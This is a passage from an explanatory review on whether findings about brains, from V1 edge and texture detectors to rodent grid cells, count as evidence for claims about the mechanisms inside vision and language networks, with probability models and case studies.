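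Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways two networks might have the same circuit. The circuits might perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, occupy the same position, connect to other parts in the same way, or have a similar geometry. Trott tested timing and position for attention heads that attend to the previous token, using language models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in nearly every case, but their positions varied considerably. A researcher could reasonably expect a new model of this kind to contain such a head, but would not know in advance where it was.

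### From similar representations to similar circuits

A high alignment score between a brain and a network would not show that they use the same circuits. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that the popular measures analyse the geometry of a whole population's activity and disregard the tuning of individual neurons. Imagine one system with two units whose activities are *x* and *y*, and another whose two units have the activities

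(*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2

The second system is the first one rotated by 45 degrees and reflected. The distances between inputs are the same in both, so RSA gives a perfect score, and regression predicts each system perfectly from the other. Yet if *x* signals curves and *y* signals fur, only the first system has a curve detector.

Human brains differ from one another in a similar way. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people share many dimensions of visual representation, but only the few largest lie in matching places from person to person. To find the rest, researchers have to rotate one person's activity patterns to match another's. Better anatomical alignment might uncover more shared locations, but on current evidence, two people may share a representation and have different arrangements of cells producing it.

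Matching individual units would not be enough either, because different computations can produce the same activity. The disc and torus networks start from different shapes, but both end up with roughly a circle of answers. Bracci (2023) found a comparable gap between people and image networks. Both separated animals from scenes in their higher stages, and networks could learn human-like associations between objects and scenes. But this depended on how often those objects and scenes had appeared together in training, and the networks' representations of each category were less rich than people's.

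Yamins and Nayebi's theorems imply that matching populations have matching units, but only when the populations match almost exactly. Even different families of vision models don't match that closely, and two of them had an RSA score of about 0.82 in Koepke and colleagues' tests. To show that a brain and a network share a circuit, researchers would need to intervene on corresponding parts of both and find corresponding effects, as Geiger and colleagues' standard for sharing an algorithm requires.

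## How much should a match or a mismatch count?

Researchers can seldom intervene on corresponding parts of a brain and a network. More often they have a claim about the network and a separate finding about brains, and must decide how much the finding should change their confidence in the claim. A small probability model shows what the answer depends on, though it leaves out a lot and nobody has measured its inputs.

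### The value of a match

Let H be the hypothesis that a network has some feature F, and suppose neuroscientists find out whether the brain has F too. Let *s* be the chance that the network and the brain share the relevant mechanism. If they share it, either both have F or neither does. Let *b* be the chance that the brain has F if they do not share the mechanism.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. Multiplying the odds of H by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

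Suppose the brain has F. If H is true, this could happen because the mechanism is shared, with probability *s*, or because the brain has F anyway, with probability (1 − *s*)*b*. If H is false, a shared mechanism would leave the brain without F as well, so only (1 − *s*)*b* remains. The ratio for a match is therefore

[*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*] / [(1 − *s*)*b*] = 1 + *s* / ((1 − *s*)*b*)

Now suppose the brain lacks F. If H is true, the mechanism cannot be shared, and the probability is (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*). If H is false, a shared mechanism guarantees that the brain lacks F, which adds *s*. The ratio for a mismatch is

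(1 − *s*)(1 − *b*) / [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)]

The table gives both ratios for *s* = 0.3, with the resulting probability of H for someone who began at 50 per cent.

| Finding | F is rare (*b* = 0.02) | F is common (*b* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Ratio 22, H rises to 96% | Ratio 1.5, H rises to 61% |
| Mismatch | Ratio 0.70, H falls to 41% | Ratio 0.32, H falls to 24% |

A match counts for most when it is surprising. If nearly every brain would have F whatever its mechanism, finding F in one is only weak evidence about the network. A mismatch counts for more when the missing feature is one that most brains have. Most brains would lack a rare feature anyway, so its absence lowers the ratio only to about 1 − *s*, here 0.7. If *s* is 0, both ratios are 1, and a finding about the brain has no bearing on the network.

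Curve detectors probably belong in the right-hand column. Objects have curved outlines, so cells that respond to curves would be of some use to an animal however it recognised objects. Finding such cells in the cortex therefore adds little to the seven arguments about unit 3b:379. A more unusual feature would be a better test, such as fine texture next to coarse texture, which some InceptionV1 units respond to.

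A ratio of 22 sounds decisive, but it may leave H improbable. Suppose nobody has tested the network yet, and F is as unlikely there as in an unrelated brain, at 2 per cent. A match then raises the probability of H to only 31 per cent:

*s* + (1 − *s*)*b* = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.314

The network certainly has F if the mechanism is shared, and otherwise F is as unlikely as before. So a brain finding alone can't raise the probability of a rare feature much above *s*. The 96 per cent in the table applies only if tests on the network have already brought H to even odds.

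In the model, a feature is either shared or not, and sharing is equally likely whether or not H is true. Both assumptions are crude. The right value of *s* also depends on the claim. It should be higher for "3b:379 detects curves" than for an account of how the unit does so, because two systems can represent the same thing but compute it differently. Alignment scores for whole layers are not estimates of *s*, because a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that any particular feature has a 30 per cent chance of being shared.

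### Why many matches are worth less

In practice, researchers learn only that somebody has reported F in the brain, and reports can be wrong. Suppose neuroscientists look for a rare feature because a network seems to have it, and their methods would falsely detect it in 5 per cent of brains that lack it. Even if they never miss a real case, the ratio for a reported match falls from 22 to 5.5. If a more lenient search raises the false-positive rate to 30 per cent, the ratio is only 1.7. A brain contains so many cells that researchers can find something resembling almost any feature, unless they specify beforehand what would count as a match.

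Searching a network for a feature because brains have it can produce false positives. If one unit in a hundred passes a test for the feature by chance, about ten of the 1,000 or so units in InceptionV1's early vision will pass even if the network doesn't have the feature. The remedy is to test the candidates more strictly, as Olah and colleagues did with unit 3b:379.

It is also easy to count the same finding twice. Someone who considers F more probable because brains have it has already used the finding to set the prior, the starting probability in *Evaluating Explanations*. Citing the match again as further support would, in the untested example above, raise H from 31 to 91 per cent without any new information. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) discusses a stronger objection by the philosopher Paul Bartha, who argues that the facts behind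 an analogy already belong to our background knowledge, so stating the analogy can't change any probabilities. At most, it shows that a hypothesis is plausible enough to take seriously. This seems right for long-established findings, such as the edge-detecting cells in visual cortex, which everybody in the field knew about before InceptionV1 was trained. It does not apply to a new experiment whose result nobody could have predicted.

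Unreported failures lead readers to overestimate *s*. If a team looks in the brain for 20 rare features that a network definitely has, finds one and publishes only that one, readers may conclude that brains and networks often agree. But if *b* is 0.02 for each feature, the team would find at least one of the 20 about a third of the time even if the two systems shared nothing. A reader who knew about the 19 failures would put *s* at no more than about 0.05. At that value, a match on another rare feature has a ratio of 3.6, not 22.

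Training data made by people cause a different problem. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and InceptionV1 learned from photographs sorted into categories that people chose. If human brains distinguish two things, the text or labels often reflect the distinction, and a network can learn it from them. A finding about human brains may then be good evidence that the network represents the distinction, but it is poor evidence about the mechanism, because the data could have produced the match whichever mechanism the network uses.

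### The extrapolator's circle

The calculation takes *s* as given, but finding a good value for it may be the hardest part. To know whether a brain and a network share a mechanism, a researcher seems to need to know the network's mechanism already, which would make evidence from the brain unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, a 2008 book on applying results from one population to another.

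In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott explains Steel's solution through the book's main example. Aflatoxins, which are poisons that moulds produce, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, so the question was whether people are more like rats or mice. People exposed to aflatoxins did have more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. It would have been unethical to settle the matter by giving people the poison.

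Steel's answer is comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the chain of steps in the animal, then compare only the steps where the animal and the human are most likely to differ. It is best to compare a late step that every effect must pass through, because earlier differences matter only if they change what happens there. The body processes aflatoxins in two phases. The first is similar in mice, rats and humans, but in the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Comparisons of DNA damage also favoured the rat, so the researchers could conclude that it was the better guide without tracing the whole path from poison to cancer in humans. In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, Guala (2010) calls this the best analysis of such inferences so far, but suggests that some may succeed without it.

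*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) replies that Steel has not escaped the circle. Every comparison in the example relied on a study of humans or human cells, and the paper argues that such a study makes the corresponding study of rats redundant. That claim is too strong, because the human studies covered only a few steps, and the evidence connecting those steps to cancer came from the experiments on rats.

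Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that researchers may be wrong about which step every effect has to pass through. For example, doctors once gave certain heart patients drugs that suppress irregular beats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths, but the drugs activated another mechanism that nobody suspected. In a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5 per cent of those taking either of two such drugs died of irregular heart rhythms or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 per cent of those taking a placebo.

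Networks can bypass a step too. When researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later components sometimes take over part of its work, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies with the input. They describe a similar effect in zebra finches, which immediately stop singing properly when one brain region is temporarily silenced but recover after permanent damage to the same region. A researcher who found the same late step in a brain and a network would still need to check that nothing bypasses it.

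Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, identifies another limit. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and had already developed cancer, and the question was whether the exposure had caused the cancers. Policymakers more often want to predict the effect of something that has never happened in the target population. For instance, mosquito nets may have reduced malaria in one region, but people elsewhere might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever received a net, no existing records can show what they would do with one. This is less of a problem for networks, because a researcher can supply a new input or ablate a unit and observe what happens. The problem remains for claims about a model that nobody has trained yet.

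Researchers who study a trained network are therefore in a much better position than the toxicologists were. Suppose that neuroscientists have a five-step account of how the cortex performs some task, and that researchers check one of the steps in a network. If a shared mechanism would always pass the check and a different one would pass by luck a fifth of the time, passing raises *s* from 0.3 to 0.68:

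0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68

A match on a rare feature elsewhere in the account now has a ratio of about 108 instead of 22, and a match on a common feature has a ratio of 3.7 instead of 1.5. Each further check makes the brain a better guide to the remaining steps but leaves fewer of them to learn about. The brain becomes redundant only when researchers have checked every step, which may never happen in a large network because searching for a circuit can be infeasible even when checking a proposed one is quick.

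### Can sound waves confirm a claim about black holes?

Some philosophers doubt that an experiment on one system can ever confirm a claim about a different kind of system. The debate has mainly been about black holes. In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off thermal radiation, but it would be far too faint to detect against the background radiation that fills space. In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying fluids instead. If water drains from a bathtub faster than sound travels through water, sound from below the drain can't escape upwards, just as light can't escape from a black hole. Suitable fluids obey equations of the same form as those in Hawking's calculation, and should emit sound where a black hole would emit light. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported signs of this effect in an extremely cold gas.

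Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that results like Steinhauer's could, under strict conditions, make it more likely that black holes radiate. Physicists need more than matching equations, because Hawking's calculation involves waves so short that the theories behind it probably fail, and the fluid version has the same problem at the scale of molecules. They also need a universality argument, which is a reason to think that these fine details make no difference in either system, and they need to observe the effect in several different materials.

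In their later probability model, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues represent the universality argument as support for a general assumption, X, that both systems might satisfy. If nothing connects the two systems, an experiment on the fluid doesn't change the probability of the black-hole model (*s* = 0 above). If X connects them and is uncertain, a successful experiment makes X more probable, which makes the black-hole model more probable too. If X is already certain, the experiment doesn't change the model's probability. Likewise, someone already certain that anything that recognises objects must detect curves would learn nothing about a network from finding curve cells in a monkey.

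Their model also shows that repeating the experiment in new materials has diminishing returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X has a probability of 0.6, and that the black-hole model has a probability of 0.9 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false. Each experiment succeeds with a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.4 if not. One success raises the probability of the black-hole model from 66 to 75 per cent, and a second raises it to 81, but no number of successes can raise it above 90, because the model could be false even if X is true. Similarly, finding F in mice, monkeys and people might show that animals generally need it for some task, but the network could still be an exception. The three findings are also not independent, since these species may have inherited F from a common ancestor.

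In *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) object that the argument begs the question. It assumes that Hawking's model describes real black holes, which already implies that they radiate. No experiment on a fluid can test that assumption. The universality calculations don't help, because they rest on further assumptions about black holes. One is that a basic symmetry of relativity fails at very small scales, but conventional experiments suggest that the symmetry probably holds there.

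Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, think both sides overstate their case. They agree that universality calculations and a variety of materials provide little support by themselves. But they point out that Crowther and colleagues' reasoning would also have ruled out Galileo's argument for mountains on the Moon. Galileo compared wavy lines on the Moon's surface with the shadows that mountains cast on Earth. His comparison assumed that light also travels in straight lines on the Moon. Although nobody could go there to check, the shadows were surely some evidence of mountains.

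Nappo and Cangiotti prefer three conditions from the philosopher Mary Hesse. The two systems must share real similarities and not just equations, those similarities must be causally relevant to the similarity being predicted, and no known difference may undermine the comparison. A comparison of visual cortex with InceptionV1 might meet these conditions for the claim that a unit detects curves. Both systems process images in stages and have to recognise objects, which is a plausible cause of curve detection in each. The comparison would fail for a claim about the timing of spikes, because InceptionV1's units don't spike.

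Crowther and colleagues object only to inferences about targets that nobody can reach. Researchers can test whether a network fits a proposed description, so the objection does not rule out using brains as evidence about networks. Their warning about circular reasoning does apply to universality in the interpretability researchers' sense. Olah and colleagues can fairly cite curve cells in animals as support for universality, as long as nobody then uses universality, supported by those same cells, to argue that 3b:379 must be a curve detector. Evidence for a high *s* has to come from other features.

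Researchers can also test the network directly, and a direct test can provide as much evidence as a match with the brain. Suppose a test gives a positive result 90 per cent of the time when F is present and 4 per cent of the time when it is absent. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 22.5, about the same as a surprising match with the brain, and it requires no guess about whether the two systems share a mechanism. Physicists have no such test for a black hole, but interpretability researchers have many for networks. However, Wang and Veitch's success in steering with random attention heads suggests that a test can give a false positive far more often than 4 per cent of the time. A surprising match with the brain is most useful when nobody knows how often the available tests are wrong.

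## What have comparisons with animal vision and navigation shown?

The best-studied comparisons between network units and animal cells come from vision and navigation. These comparisons differ widely in how surprising the match is and in how researchers found it.

### Edges and curves

In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two types of cell in the primary visual cortex, or V1. Simple cells respond to light and dark stripes at one orientation, but only when the stripes fall in the right places. Complex cells also prefer one orientation, but they respond wherever the stripes fall. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell gets this tolerance by combining signals from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation.

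Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* that the idea of building tolerant detectors from simpler ones inspired the design of convolutional networks, the family that includes InceptionV1. InceptionV1 learned its edge detectors in training, but they were no surprise after Olshausen and Field's result. Researchers also discovered curve detectors in animals before finding them in artificial networks. The match is only weak evidence about unit 3b:379, because curves are a natural thing for any vision system to detect.

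### An unexpected detector turns up in mice

The fifteen InceptionV1 units that respond to fine texture next to coarse texture are a better test, because the unexpected finding in the network came first. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* described them in January 2021. They are in layer 3a, just before the layer with the curve detectors. The "frequency" in their name is spatial frequency, which measures how finely a pattern varies across an image, so fur has a high spatial frequency and a clear sky has a low one. One image that excites the units shows a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background.

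The weights show how the units do this. Most of the strongest inputs come from two groups of units in the layer below, one responding to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. Every detector uses the same two groups. On one side of the detector's field of view, the fine-pattern group excites it and the coarse-pattern group inhibits it, and on the other side the roles are reversed. Rotating this arrangement produces the other members of the family.

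The detectors mainly help later units find the edges of objects. Of the 20 units in layer 3b with the strongest connections from the detectors, eight help detect boundaries, and many units in that layer respond regardless of which side is the fine one. Three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, have similar families of detectors, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers.

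A 2023 preprint, published in final form in *Nature Neuroscience* in February 2026, reported cells with a similar two-part preference in mouse V1. Ding and colleagues wanted a general way to find a cell's invariances, the changes to an image that leave its response strong, and were not looking for high-low frequency detectors. There are far too many possible images to show a mouse, so they used an inception loop, a method that uses a network to do most of the searching.

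On the first day, an awake mouse sees 5,100 photographs for half a second each. Its brain cells carry a protein that glows when they are active, and a microscope records thousands of them at once. Overnight, the researchers train several convolutional networks to predict each cell's response to any image. They use these networks to generate the image that should excite a given cell most. They then generate 20 more images that differ from one another as much as possible but still have a predicted response of at least 85 per cent of the maximum. On the second day, they show the generated images to the same mouse and record from the same cells.

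The networks predicted responses to new photographs fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.71 across 33,714 cells from 14 mice, after allowing for the noise in each cell's responses. For many cells, one part of the cell's field of view contained nearly the same pattern in all 20 images, while the other contained different pieces of a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. The part with the changing texture had the finer pattern in 77 per cent of cells.

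In living mice, the 20 varied images produced 75 per cent of the response to the best image, not far below the predicted 85 per cent. The researchers also tested other images, using groups of several hundred cells:

| Images shown to living mice | Response, compared with the 20 varied images |
|---|---|
| The best image with random changes | 55% |
| Pieces of photographs that resemble the best image | 63% |
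| One texture across the whole field of view | 31% |
| A fixed pattern in one part and a texture in the other | 86% |

The images in the first two rows were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the 20 varied images. The cells therefore tolerated some specific changes, not just small ones. The last two rows support the division into two parts, since a texture across the whole field did much worse than one confined to one part.

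### How independent is the mouse evidence?

This experiment used a deep network to select the images, and the result resembles one that researchers had already found in a deep network. Perhaps convolutional networks tend to select images of this kind regardless of how the cells respond.

Several checks by Ding and colleagues make it unlikely that the two-part structure is an artifact of their method. When they ran the same procedure on simulated simple and complex cells, it produced the striped patterns that such cells should prefer, with hardly any difference in fineness between the two parts. Changing the predictive network's design or the image-generation method gave similar images for the same mouse cells. Recording with electrodes instead of a microscope gave similar measurements of the two-part structure. Most importantly, the living cells responded to the images, which would not be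 expected if the structure existed only in the model.

The claim about spatial frequency most resembles the network finding, but the evidence for it is weaker and depends most on a network, the predictive model. The researchers tested the claim directly by taking photographs of birds and replacing the bird and its background with stripes that could differ in fineness, orientation or both. Almost all the modelled V1 cells, 99.1 per cent, preferred an image with a boundary to one with uniform stripes. The preferred boundary involved a difference in fineness alone for 39.2 per cent of cells, in orientation alone for 21.6 per cent and in both for 38.3 per cent. But the researchers ran this test only on the model. Living mice saw generated images in which one part was usually finer, and their cells responded, but the two parts also differed in other ways.

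The mouse experiment and InceptionV1's training also both used photographs from the ImageNet collection. Photographs with blurred backgrounds might make a predictive model especially good at capturing responses to blur, but they could hardly have given the mice's cells a preference for blur in a single day.

The mouse cells and the network units may both help to find boundaries, but they also differ in what they detect. Either side of an InceptionV1 detector can contain almost any pattern of the right fineness, whereas in the mouse the coarse side has to contain a particular pattern. When Ding, Tran and colleagues let the patterns on both sides shift in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, the 2025 version of their preprint, the mouse cells' predicted response fell to 69 per cent of its level with one side fixed.

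The experiment also doesn't establish that they have the same circuit. Ding and colleagues examined some wiring, using a dataset called MICrONS that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with electron microscope images of the connections. They studied 19 cells and the 570 cells that receive signals from them. The receiving cells tolerated more variation than the sending ones. On a scale where a typical simple cell scores 0 and a typical complex cell scores 1, the average increase was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. This small difference fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea that tolerance is built in stages. It doesn't show whether a bipartite cell gets its preference from separate groups of fine-pattern and coarse-pattern cells, as the units in InceptionV1 do. Ding and colleagues expect more complete wiring data to make it possible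 to test this.

The 2025 preprint's abstract suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The abstract in *Nature Neuroscience* omits this claim, and the discussion says only that both kinds of system may share the two-part preference. That is a more reasonable conclusion to draw from one kind of cell in one species.

The mouse cells do not change the account of InceptionV1's fifteen units, because that account rests on the weights and on tests of the network, but they help explain why the network learned such units. Mice do not learn to see from photographs, so similar cells in mice make it more likely that differences in texture are a generally useful sign of a boundary, and less likely that the units are a by-product of photography, in which a lens often blurs everything behind the subject. The match is also surprising enough to raise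 the estimated chance that a feature of InceptionV1 has some counterpart in animals. But one reported match does not show how many of the network's other families of units have no counterpart.

### Texture and categories

Image networks can represent shapes, even though most rely more on texture than people do. InceptionV1, for example, has units for curves, circles, spirals and object boundaries. A network can detect a shape in its early layers but give it little weight when classifying the image.

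This mismatch therefore has little bearing on whether 3b:379 detects curves, but it does matter for claims about what the curve detector contributes to the network's final answer. Even if people recognise dogs by their outlines, curve detectors may not be essential to InceptionV1's recognition of dogs. Ablating the curve detectors and measuring the errors would test this much better than reasoning from human vision.

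Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists first found cells that respond to faces, then used brain lesions, drugs and electrical stimulation to establish that these cells take part in recognising faces. Researchers also found units in image networks that respond to particular kinds of object, but a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on it. Other experiments on networks showed that some selective units did have a causal role. Finding face cells in the brain may be a reason to look for face units in a network, but it doesn't show how much the network uses them.

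### How rodents keep track of where they are

Navigation provides the most instructive mismatch between brains and artificial networks, although researchers first reported it as a match. In 2005 neuroscientists discovered grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that sends signals to the hippocampus. Unlike place cells, which fire at one or a few spots, grid cells fire at many spots that form a regular hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells belong to groups called modules, within which the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted by different amounts. A rodent has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one to the next.

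*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews two decades of work on what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington consider it well established that grid cells support path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. For example, when researchers removed a type of receptor from the brain region containing grid cells in mice, grid cells stopped working normally but other cells that respond to location were unaffected, and the mice got worse at tasks that require path integration.

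A simplified example shows why a repeating code suits this task. Suppose an animal has to distinguish 60 positions along a corridor. With one place cell for each position, it needs 60 cells. It could instead have three modules, with three, four and five cells, where the cells in each module take turns as the animal walks. The remainders when *n* is divided by 3, 4 and 5 then determine which cells are active at position *n*. No two of the 60 positions have the same three remainders, so 12 cells are enough. Updating is easy too, because one step forward always activates the next cell in each module, wherever the animal is. If each cell fired at several random positions instead, the animal would have to learn a separate rule for every combination.

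In the leading account of the mechanism, the cells of a module are connected so that activity forms a single patch. Other cells, which respond to both position and direction of movement, push the patch in the direction the animal is moving. Estimates of the connections between the two types of cell, based on spike timing, match the shifted pattern this account predicts.

### Do networks that track position learn grid cells?

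In 2018 two teams reported that grid-like units appear when recurrent networks learn to track position. A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself, so it can carry information forward in time. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained such networks to report their coordinates from speed and direction. Banino and colleagues, in *Nature*, reported grid-like units in what they called a generic network trained to path integrate. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, later offered a mathematical explanation of why hexagonal lattices form if units cannot have negative activity.

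Some of these lattices were weaker evidence for convergence than they first seemed. Nobody had programmed them, and they seemed very unlikely to appear by coincidence, but Sorscher and colleagues themselves found that the hexagonal patterns in Banino and colleagues' network were indistinguishable from smoothed random noise.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the general claim by training more than 11,000 networks. Each received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide, and had to output its position. They varied the network design, the training method and the form of the output. A network passed if its average error was below 10 centimetres. They used a lenient test for lattices, counting a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit's lattice score was above a threshold.

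Most networks learned to track position, but few had any grid-like units. Whether they did depended mainly on the form of the output:

| What the network had to output | Tracked position? | Grid-like units? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, either as x and y or as distance and angle | Mostly | No |
| Units that each respond around one spot | Mostly | Almost never |
| The same, with a ring of inhibition around each spot | Mostly | Often, if the width was right |
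| The same, with varied widths and several spots per unit | Yes | No |

The outputs in the last three rows are meant to resemble place cells. In the third row, the target activity at distance *d* from a unit's preferred spot is roughly a narrow bump minus a wider one:

A exp(−*d*² / 2σ₁²) − B exp(−*d*² / 2σ₂²), with σ₂ larger than σ₁

Any such pattern can be broken down into waves. A single bump consists mostly of long waves, and no one length dominates. Subtracting a wider bump from it removes the longest waves and leaves one length dominant. A network that has to reproduce these targets efficiently will tend to represent waves of that length, and three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice. The form of the output therefore favours a lattice before the network has learned anything about movement.

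The widths in the formula also determine the lattice spacing. Doubling both widths doubles the dominant wavelength, and Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the spacing in their networks increased with the width they chose. Nearly all the networks with lattices had only one spacing, whereas a rodent's grid cells have several. Real place cells do not have the ring of inhibition, and their preferred spots vary in size and number. When the researchers made the outputs more varied in these ways, the networks still tracked position well, but the grid-like units disappeared.

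The 11,000 networks are not a random sample, so the share with grid-like units doesn't estimate how often such units arise in general. If anything, the sample favored the original claim, because Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had produced lattices before.

### The reply, and what remains of the match

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that these results were unsurprising because their theory already specified the conditions for hexagonal lattices, and the lattices appeared exactly when those conditions held. The team included Yamins and Nayebi, who later proved the theorems about hard tasks and matching units.

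Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory concerns the wave structure of the outputs, not path integration. Sorscher's team had itself found lattices in networks that received no information about movement and only learned to reproduce the same targets. Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed how well the theory predicts results. Most of their networks had no lattices even in settings where the theory allows them, and one setting that produced lattices did so from only one of three random starting points. The reply had reported that lattices were robust for widths between 11 and 13 centimetres, but they proved fragile between 8 and 20.

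The two teams also disagreed about outputs without the inhibitory ring, which would be easier to defend biologically. Sorscher's team released code that produced square lattices from these outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a different type of network and relied on dropout, which randomly switches off half the units at a time during training. When they reduced or removed the dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network still tracked its position. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) separately tested the theory's biological assumptions in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* and concluded that grid cells in brains and grid-like units in networks probably have different origins.

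Both sides accept that the form of the output decides whether a lattice appears. Dorrell and Whittington think the need for careful tuning matters little, because a brain could simply have the right settings. They see the inhibitory ring as a more serious problem, since place cells lack it. But they also consider path integration more important than Schaeffer and colleagues do. Models that only encode position produce lattices in two groups of orientations, 30 degrees apart, which nobody has seen in animals. When a network also has to track movement, the lattices line up as they do in a real module. Several modules appear only in models that combine path integration with a demanding code for position and with biological limits, such as a penalty on activity and a requirement that it never be negative.

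So networks can learn something close to the rodent's solution, but only under constraints that the rodent has and most networks lack. An interpretability researcher who saw that one of the 11,000 networks tracks position accurately, and expected to find grid cells in it because rodents have them, would usually be wrong. Tracking position in a small room is evidently easy enough to have more than one solution. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the grid code is valuable because it can represent an enormous range of positions and resists errors, neither of which such a room requires. They would expect single units to match single cells only when a task's demands outweigh the peculiarities of each system.

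The dispute also suggests that a network can get an excellent alignment score for a brain area while mostly lacking that area's best-known feature. A 2021 study by Nayebi and colleagues found that networks of this kind could predict activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice could, which is close to what the second condition of 3M++ requires. But when Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks with the same kind of output, they found few grid cells and usually just one grid spacing. They suspect that the scores were high partly because the networks' activity varied in many independent ways, which gives linear regression more to work with. Networks whose activity varied in more ways did score higher, and other groups found the same relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in people. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does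 not prove their explanation.

### Counting characters in a language model

Place cells have also appeared in an explanation of a language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, such as an old email. The model receives tokens, not letters, so its input contains no explicit character counts. To break a line correctly, it has to compute how many characters the line already contains, compare this with the usual width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

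Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that represent the number of characters so far in a line. Each is active over a limited range, such as about 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlap and get wider further along the line. The researchers compare these features to place cells in an animal running along a track. Other features are active when a certain number of characters remain, and the researchers compare these to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall. They also say that the widening resembles how the brain represents numbers, and that the analogies are not perfect.

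The evidence comes from the model itself. Its average activity for each character count from 1 to 150 lies along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation. Removing these dimensions substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one example, where the current line was 42 characters long, replacing the activity for that count with the average activity for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

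The researchers also used their account to predict a mistake. Some of the attention heads that help with counting attend to the previous line break, but they also respond to @@, which marks positions in lists of changes to computer code. Inserting @@ into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. The team tried 180 pairs of characters, and only a few had such a strong effect, most of them related to code. Gurnee and colleagues call this a visual illusion but say they are not claiming a direct analogy with human illusions.

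These findings would stand even if place cells turned out to be an artefact of neuroscientists' recordings. The hypothesis did not come from the comparison with place cells either. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the count with simple probes, but made little progress because they did not yet know which quantities the model kept separate. They found the mechanism after using an automatic method to extract millions of features and tracing which of them influenced the line break. The comparison describes the result in terms neuroscientists will recognise, and the team hopes it will encourage the two fields to work together. Evidence from other networks gives the result better support than the comparison does. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up using openly available models, also reports features that are each most active around a particular position.

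The analogy with animal navigation could have misled researchers who treated it as evidence about the model's algorithm. Counting characters along a line is a simple kind of path integration, with the length of each token as a step. In the leading account of how rodents do this, each movement shifts a patch of neural activity a little further. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't appear to use this mechanism. It has the whole line available at once, so it does not need to update a running total. Several attention heads each estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, assuming an average of about four characters per token, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 97 per cent.

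## What have comparisons with human memory, language and reasoning shown?

Researchers compare language models with people because people are the only animals that read, do sums and write about one another's feelings. In five such comparisons, researchers sometimes used cognitive science to decide what to look for inside a model, and sometimes only to name what they had already found. Cognitive science rarely provided evidence about how a model works, partly because the models learned from text that people wrote.

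### Induction heads and free recall

If a language model reads the words "light, cat, table, water" and then "light, cat" again, it will usually predict "table", even if the list is new to it. Much of this ability comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. Interpretability researchers had described these heads by 2022, without relying on psychology.

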